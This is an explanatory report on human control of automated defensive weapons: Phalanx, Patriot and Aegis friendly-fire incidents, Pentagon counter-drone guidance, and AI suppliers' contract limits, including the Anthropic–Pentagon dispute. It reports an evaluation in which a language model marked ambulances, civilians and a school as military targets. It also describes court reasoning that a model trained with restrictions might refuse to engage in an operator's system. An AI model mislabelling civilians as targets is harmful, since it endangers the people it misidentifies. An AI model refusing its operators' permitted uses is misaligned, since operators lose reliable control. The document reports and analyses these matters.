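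Once commanders have specified all eight parts, the word "defensive" adds little. The law of war doesn't give defensive fire a separate standard, since Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". US policy does use the word to help decide whether a weapon is exempt from senior review. But a vague defensive purpose can allow a robot to shoot at tanks that haven't attacked it, which a requirement that the target be flying towards the base would rule out.

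There is good reason to tell the commander what the gun is for, since a list of limits may not cover every case and knowing the purpose may help the commander handle the unexpected. But this doesn't help once the gun is in automatic mode, because the software can apply only the limits that people have given it.

### Three incidents at sea

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was one of four allied warships shelling an Iraqi-held island when an anti-ship missile came towards them. A British destroyer shot it down. The Missouri's crew also launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that confuses missiles. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* reports an estimate from the Missouri's former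 executive officer that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through the thin upper metal of a bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

People set the Jarrett's gun to automatic and launched the chaff. As far as the Pentagon's account shows, the gun then selected the chaff as a target and fired by itself, so this was an autonomous engagement. The Pentagon says the gun "malfunctioned" but doesn't explain how. Either the gun worked as designed and the software's targeting criteria were too loose to exclude the chaff, or something broke. In both cases, no limit on the gun's sector kept it from firing towards a friendly ship. Blocking that direction would have protected the Missouri from the Jarrett's gun, but the gun couldn't then have fired at a missile coming from there.

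The Missouri had four Phalanx guns of its own. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the crew switched them from standby to automatic, but the guns never fired. So guns of the same type in the same mode can behave differently a few miles apart.

The second incident happened on 4 June 1996, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. An American A-6E Intruder was towing a target so that the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri could practise with its Phalanx guns. The Yūgiri shot down the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the destroyer picked them up.

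At first, the gun itself seemed to be at fault. Japanese defence officials said it was supposed to be programmed so that it couldn't hit the plane (The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996)). But in October, a Japanese investigation blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain, who had failed to notice the mistake (The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996)).

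The gun therefore fired on a human order, but it hit an aircraft the officer never meant to attack. It is unclear from the published findings whether an operator pointed the gun at the Intruder or its radar locked on unaided. If the radar locked on unaided, the officer controlled only when the gun fired, so having a human in the loop for the firing order did not protect against hitting the wrong target.

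The length of the tow cable affects how much the early order mattered. American officials put it at about 2.5 miles and a Japanese official at 100 metres, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. At the Intruder's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been 23 seconds behind it on the longer cable but little more than half a second behind on the shorter one. Waiting for confirmation could have kept the aircraft and target well apart if the cable was the longer one, but the shorter one would have left almost no room for error, whoever gave the order.

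The third incident was a successful interception, but the human role in it is the least clear. On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. The missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship, a senior defence official confirmed to Navy Times (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). US destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*.

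The official wouldn't say why the ship's longer-range weapons hadn't stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested that it may have flown low over the water and come into view late. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) notes that Central Command didn't specify whether the Gravely was the target.

None of these reports states the gun's mode. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, the range at which Phalanx usually opens fire, so automatic fire is likely, but a crew member could have given the order. The Gravely incident therefore doesn't prove that the gun fired without a human order, or that a person gave one in time. It does show why captains accept automatic fire, since a missile that close may be only six seconds away.

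### Drones don't fit the old limits

A missile can be recognized by its speed, but many drones fly no faster than a bird or a light aircraft. Drones range from hovering quadcopters to aircraft the size of a small plane. Some carry explosives, some carry only cameras, and some belong to hobbyists who flew them there by mistake. This makes it much harder to write the limits on object and trajectory that do most to justify automatic fire against missiles. C-RAM gun crews already face this problem. In an official caption from Al Asad Air Base in Iraq, Smith (2021) listed sophisticated drones among the threats the crews were there to stop.

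Engineers may use cameras and machine learning to distinguish drones from other objects. ARI contrasts such software with older air defences, which follow fixed rules that engineers can trace after a failure. A trained model can be wrong with high confidence in surroundings unlike its training data. A commander can understand and approve a limit such as "faster than a certain speed and heading for the ship", but if the limit is "whatever the model labels a hostile drone", it depends partly on the training data.

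Lack of time is also a weaker argument for automatic fire against drones. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs more than two minutes to cover the 6,000 yards that the missile covers in 18 seconds. That is usually enough time for a person to look at a camera picture and call the local air traffic controllers. But 40 drones arriving together could leave only three seconds for each. A commander might therefore reasonably require approval to fire on a single drone and allow automatic fire in a mass attack, provided somebody has decided how many drones count as a mass attack.

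US policy has loosened two of the limits for bases at home. Guidance that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in December 2025 lets commanders act against drones beyond the boundary of their installation, according to Smith (2026), in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said that unauthorised flights are a surveillance threat even before they reach the perimeter. A drone that films a base from outside is a real threat, but it isn't flying at anyone, so its trajectory doesn't show that an attack is under way. If "defence" includes stopping that drone, a person has to judge what the flight is for.

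### The September memorandum and its correction

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone systems into use faster. A spokesperson for his task force said it would not put up with slow bureaucracy while the threat was developing quickly, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. ExecutiveGov summarises the changes to approval:

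- Lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will escape extensive review.
- The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Officials must use another unit's or agency's existing approvals and test results to speed up their own decisions.
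- If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues.
- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

The memorandum also calls for a single process for connecting systems to military networks and for faster access to radio frequencies.

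These changes concern permission to field a system, not to fire it. The official release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memorandum leaves existing policies on operational use unchanged. Those policies include the rules under section 130i of Title 10, the law on protecting certain military sites in the United States from drones. The senior review of autonomous weapons is also not among the four barriers the release lists. A new gun that fires at drones by itself would still need that review unless it qualified for an exemption.

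Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the changes mostly concern legal support and review. The first version had assigned legal support to a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's unmanned-systems programmes. The new version removes that official and sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. It also deletes a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with the deputy's help. The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the change. The corrected guidance keeps the push for speed, and officials must still record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction".

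The task force thus has more influence over how legal reviews reach the general counsel, though its main job is to get counter-drone systems working. The general counsel still receives the reviews, so this doesn't make them unsound, but an official who refuses a system must now defend the refusal in writing to the body promoting such systems. ARI wants Congress to push in the other direction by requiring suppliers of military AI to document known failures and suitable uses before they win a contract.

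Sharing approvals makes sense for some parts of the envelope. If one base has established that a gun's ammunition is safe to store and its radar works as described, another gains little by repeating the tests. Sharing is harder to justify for airspace, because a gun that the Army has cleared for a desert range may be used against the same drones beside a civilian airport, where a false alarm could put a passenger aircraft in the line of fire. The safety review has to be repeated only if the airport counts as a "material change."

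## Patriot and Aegis: two ways a defensive system killed the wrong people

Phalanx guns hit a friendly battleship in 1991 and a friendly aircraft in 1996, but killed no one. Errors involving larger defensive systems have been fatal. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system, which is designed to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which used the Aegis combat system to link its radar, computers and missiles, shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people.

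Patriot's software wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile, and its operators relied on that classification. On the Vincennes, Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew came to believe it was a fighter diving towards them.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was starting its descent to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They queried the track for a friendly identification signal, got no answer and launched.

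Patriot classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a signal identifying them as friendly. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because engineers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. These criteria were the part of the engagement envelope that defined the target, and they were too loose for airspace with many friendly aircraft. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

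Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have prevented the classification. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but the battery hadn't loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure would presumably have disabled Mode 1 as well.

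The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace to compare with their own radar. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode". Here "autonomous" refers to the missing link with headquarters and doesn't mean that the battery fired by itself.

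Whether the battery did fire by itself depends on a different setting. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, writes that an operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. But Hawley writes that a precaution introduced after the accident let batteries "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that they were already using it. The public evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the battery was a semi-autonomous weapon or an operator-supervised autonomous one.

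In either mode, the crew had about a minute to accept or reject the software's classification. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They followed their rules of engagement, which the inquiry also criticised for allowing such a mistake.

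### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired again. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody switched a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the supposed missile and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead. White was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004)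 reports that two Patriots downed his aircraft and killed him instantly.

The details of this sequence come from Hawley, who worked on the Army's human-factors study of the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published only a summary of its findings, which doesn't reconstruct either engagement. Both accounts begin with an error by the machine, but the summary's wording implies that Patriot classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile, whereas in Hawley's account the aircraft was in the wrong place.

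If Hawley is right, this was an autonomous engagement, even though it followed a human order. Nobody selected the F/A-18, and the director did not intend to fire at anything. The standby rule was supposed to add a human decision before each shot, but the director made that decision without realising what it would do. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch, a criticism Hawley calls hindsight.

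### Why supervision decays

Patriot did its main job well in Iraq. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles, of which eight were successes and the ninth probably was. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements, nearly one in five, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so the rate per flight was about one shootdown in 20,000. An operator looking at a missile symbol needs to know the rate per engagement, because it shows how often such a symbol is wrong when the system is about to fire.

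The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Operators were supposed to catch the mistakes. Hawley's explanation of why they don't starts with Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and commanders in a nuclear war would accept risks that would be unacceptable in Kuwait. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and returning bombers, where its software is "brittle", meaning it handles ambiguous cases badly.

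The ambiguous cases are therefore left to people, and automation makes people worse at them in several ways:

- They have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".
- Long periods without a failure teach them to trust the system, so they skip checks they would otherwise make.
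- They get less practice in controlling engagements themselves. When something unusual happens, they notice it later and take longer to work out what to do.
- Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement without taking it over.

After using Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army made these problems worse by reducing its crews' experience and training. It assumed that more automation requires less expertise, which Hawley considers a common but false assumption. Training rewarded drills learned by rote. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the manual requires of the operator.

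Hawley had warned about much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a stake in the claim that the warning was neglected. Both of the other inquiries also found that the Army trained crews to trust the system, but they offer less support for his claim about boredom. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol, queried the track and fired within the time available, so inattention doesn't seem to have been the problem. They had little reason or means to doubt what they saw. Hawley's points about vigilance draw on wider research into automation, and the aircraft-recognition experiments on automation bias didn't test people after long, uneventful watches.

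He does not oppose automatic defence. He argues that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each shot, and that trusting the software too little would then be as dangerous as trusting it too much.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

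Aegis detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", following standing orders. The identification supervisor then read an IFF code that the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner never sent that code. The supervisor had selected its track, but his identification display kept receiving signals from a fixed distance until he changed the setting by hand. He left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the code, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried it to the ship. The supervisor reported a possible F-14, and an operator attached that label to the track on the large screen in front of the captain.

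| | Aegis data shortly before launch | The crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Above 12,000 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | Climbing throughout | Descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | A Mode III code, which civilian aircraft use | A Mode II code linked to F-14s |
| Route | Inside the air corridor, about three miles from its centre | Leaving its route to attack |

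The evidence in the left-hand column is strong. Analysts considered the tapes as good as any they had worked with, and testimony from the frigate USS Sides supported the climb and the IFF code. But the tapes did not record what the captain and his main air-defence adviser called up on their consoles, so nobody can establish what they saw.

The reports of a descent came mainly from a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. His own display would have shown a steady climb. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what he already expects. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the range, which was falling, and that others took it for the altitude. One sailor's memory of 7,800 feet is more simply explained by the airliner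 passing through that height half a minute after the missiles hit it.

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in software development and acquisition contribute to military accidents, which are usually blamed on either people or the machine. The Vincennes investigation gives this view some support. It found that the identification display didn't follow a moving target automatically and that the large screens could not show altitude in real time.

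Track numbers may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted the Sides's number, 4131. A British warship soon used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link between the ships. Somebody could still have looked up the airliner's old number, though the match in speed may be a coincidence.

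### The captain's order

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft. During that time, most of his attention was on the gunboats, and his ship was turning hard because one of its guns had jammed. He told the regional task force that he intended to engage at 20 nautical miles. Its commander agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first. The Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings and got no reply. The airliner's pilot, busy with take-off and two sets of air traffic controllers, probably wasn't monitoring the distress frequency.

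An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. He held his fire when the airliner was 20 miles away, then turned the firing key when it was about 12 miles away. Two missiles hit it 38 seconds later.

Aegis was decision support here, because people used its data to identify a threat, recommend an attack and order it. While the airliner approached, an operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the missiles, but the system rejected each request because an officer had repeatedly pressed the wrong button and not finished the authorisation. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode, but its "hold fire" setting was on.

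Senior officers disagreed about whether Rogers would have fired without the false reports. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he "might not have engaged". General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, arguing that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and that even without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated it as a possible enemy.

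Crowe was right that a climb doesn't prove an aircraft is harmless, but he weighed each error separately and didn't consider how they sounded together. Rogers heard that a fighter had left its route and was diving and accelerating towards his ship. That sounded like an attack, but every part of it was wrong or exaggerated. Eighteen miles away on the Sides, two sailors thought the track was an Iranian passenger flight, and their captain judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship and he wasn't in a gun battle.

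The first official account repeated the false version. Crowe announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his early statements with Fogarty's findings. Early claims about whether people or a machine caused such an accident deserve the same caution, since they usually come from people who were present when it happened.

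### Two claims about the human role

These cases are good evidence against the argument that a defensive system is safe as long as a person can veto its shots. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have declined to fire, but they had only a software-generated symbol and an unanswered IFF query to judge by. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, commanders had added a human step as a safeguard, and carrying out that step triggered the launch. Rogers had more than a veto, because no missile would leave the Vincennes until he turned a key.

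A veto can still be useful, since the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited before firing. But the crew needed something that could give them a reason to wait, such as a link to headquarters, a list of returning aircraft or training that included false alarms. Without any of these, a veto mainly determines who is held responsible for a mistaken shot.

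Automating the Vincennes's decision to fire would not necessarily have saved the airliner. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and it would have followed whatever rule people had given it. If the rule was to fire at any "assumed enemy" that came within 12 miles and ignored warnings, Aegis would still have hit the airliner. Requiring a descent before firing would have spared the airliner, but also an attacker that stayed level. Fogarty's opinion is the best evidence that automation would have prevented the deaths, since a computer would not have confused a climb with a dive, but he was writing about a captain with accurate information, not an automatic system.

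The Vincennes had a rule for automatically labelling some tracks as enemy. It covered only aircraft above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, about three times the airliner's speed, so it would not have labelled Flight 655 as enemy. Patriot's rule for anti-radiation missiles was much broader, and a descending Tornado met it. Whether removing people from the decision prevents an error therefore depends on how well other people wrote the rule and whether they foresaw the aircraft it would be applied to.

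Three shootdowns are too few to show which arrangement is safer on average, though they are enough to disprove a claim that one arrangement is always safe. Investigators study the flights that ended in disaster, and nobody has published a count of the airliners that operators spared because they had doubts, or of the missiles they let through out of caution.

### What changed afterwards

The Vincennes investigation led to proposals about displays, procedures and orders. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. He also wanted senior air-defence officers to confirm important reports, especially any that changed the picture just before a shot. Crist promised to correct the guidance that labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy, and suggested that the Navy study how stress affects crews. The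 defense secretary approved the report for action, but this doesn't establish which changes reached the fleet. He also had an administrative censure withdrawn, according to another copy of the file released by the U.S. Department of Defense.

After the Tornado inquiry, the Royal Air Force decided to check every aircraft's IFF by radio after take-off and to modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that the inquiry's recommendations were being implemented.

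The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4 IFF, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and improving data sharing between air-defence systems. It also wanted Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force had already barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot didn't fire again in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. It would often have been impractical, because a ballistic missile can arrive before anyone has time to ask permission.

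Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. By then the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, increased oversight of engagement decisions and begun teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But it had not substantially lengthened training, and it still reassigned people before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

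## How AI suppliers draw the line in their contracts

Engineers designed Patriot and Aegis as weapons, so their role was mostly set before any crew used them. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language, has no military role until a customer decides what to ask it and what to connect it to. Some suppliers therefore use contracts to keep their models out of certain roles. In February 2026, one such contract led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude.

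### One model, three uses

Suppose an air force buys access to a language model. An analyst has it condense 200 intelligence reports into one page, which is decision support. A targeting cell gives it descriptions of 40 vehicles and has it rank them as candidates for attack, which is target nomination. An engineer then connects the model to a drone's camera and controls. If an operator picks the vehicle and the model only directs the drone to it, the model and drone together are a semi-autonomous weapon. They become an autonomous weapon system if the model picks the vehicle and nobody has to approve the attack.

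In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how a user could deploy Claude so that it "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", determines that the criteria for an attack are met and launches the strike. In Just Security, Noah Tan writes that it is unclear where the Pentagon's definitions put AI agents that plan and carry out several steps alongside a commander. If systems are classified by what happens to their output, such an agent is part of a weapon only if its plan can lead to force without further human action.

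General-purpose models can already do some targeting work, so a customer may not need a specialised product to get a list of targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports a November 2026 test in which Vals AI, an American evaluation firm, showed models computer-generated drone images and asked them to draw boxes round military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of its responses to plain requests. In some images it also marked ambulances, medical staff and civilians. In satellite photographs of Minab, Claude marked the school as a military target in 69 per cent of responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. Anthropic called the outcomes "not acceptable". The test doesn't show how the separate models that Anthropic makes for government would behave.

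### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position on 26 February in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which he described as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

That description is narrower than the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that fire unless a supervisor stops them. A ship's gun in automatic mode still has a person who can stop it, so Amodei's words arguably don't cover it. The contract used a different phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Neither phrase makes clear whether it covers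 a weapon that a supervisor can stop.

Amodei argued mainly that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the safeguards such weapons need don't exist yet. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. On this argument the limit is temporary, since better models would remove the reason for it. But Anthropic also told the California court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and more reliable models would not remove that objection.

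The company accepted many uses. Amodei mentions intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and the version of the usage policy for Pentagon work expressly allowed offensive cyber operations. He doesn't mention ranking targets, but neither of the two exceptions prohibits it, and Claude reportedly ranked targets inside Maven during the Iran war.

Other accounts describe wider restrictions. In February Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" applications. In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained to CNBC that the company's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court order is better evidence of where the negotiations ended, because it rests on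 undisputed facts. It records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two. Fortune may have been describing terms that Anthropic had already offered to drop, and Michael may have meant newer rules that the company announced in October.

### What the Pentagon wanted

The Pentagon had been using Claude under these restrictions since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

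Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei replied in his statement that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

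Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* summarises the Pentagon's reasoning that a military that has acquired a technology must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors may not dictate how. The D.C. Circuit refers to a practical problem as well, a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas, which left officials unsure whether Claude would work as they needed. Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation is hard to reconcile with this, unless the disagreement was about what the contract meant, which would also give a commander reason to worry.

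### Two courts, two rulings

President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it, and that Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. That definition requires an "adversary" who engages in sabotage or subversion, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In Washington, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The statute behind that designation covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held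 that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation, whatever the motive.

The judges also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the limit on Pentagon use was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce it by technical means nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The majority in Washington wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic can't change a model already running on a classified network but could train the next version to refuse. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its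 claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government model after deployment, and that the court relied on training and possible updates instead.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, but Morse expected it to agree because it had reversed three panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until the court decides, the exclusion stands and contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work. In September officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael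 said in November that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

### What the other suppliers' terms prohibit

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." This red line defines the prohibited use by both a function (directing) and a type of product (autonomous weapons).

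The contract clause that OpenAI published alongside it is weaker. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore requires human control only where another rule already does, and it is hard to see what it adds once an autonomous weapon has passed the Pentagon's senior review. A second part of the clause bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions, again only where existing rules require human approval.

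OpenAI has answered the worry that the Pentagon might change its policy by saying that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) question whether this can work in the title of their essay, *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* In the published passage, the date of the directive appears only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about autonomous weapons has no date, so the Pentagon could argue that "Department policy" means the policy in force at the time of use. If OpenAI is right, the contract still preserves only a review procedure, since the directive has never banned autonomous weapons. That protection matters because a revision of the directive is pending.

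The way OpenAI supplies the model gives better support for its confidence. It runs the model in the cloud, controls its own safety software and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It doesn't put models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on such a device. A drone that has to work under jamming would, but not every weapon would, because a model in a data centre could choose a target and send its position to a munition over a data link. Neither the US definition nor the Geneva text requires the software to be on board.

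From 2018, Google's published AI principles contained a much broader restriction. They ruled out weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people. The phrase "directly facilitate" arguably covered programs that rank targets. Google removed its list of excluded applications in February 2025 and now commits to appropriate human oversight and widely accepted principles of international law. Those commitments don't specify what a person must do before an attack.

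Anthropic's newer rules are closer to the approach Google abandoned. NDTV reports that since 8 October 2026 they have prohibited using Claude to build software for targeting, fire control or engagement, or to weaponise drones. The rules restrict functions, including target nomination, even when a person approves each attack. It is unclear whether they apply to government customers, or to a user who asks Claude to rank some vehicles but doesn't build any software.

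| Wording | What it prohibits | Does it defer to policy that can change? | Summarising intelligence | Ranking candidate targets | Directing a drone that picks its own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "any lawful use" | Only what the law already prohibits | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed after any approval the rules require |
| Anthropic's limit, February 2026 | Selecting and engaging with no person in the loop | No | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited, though a supervised version is arguable |
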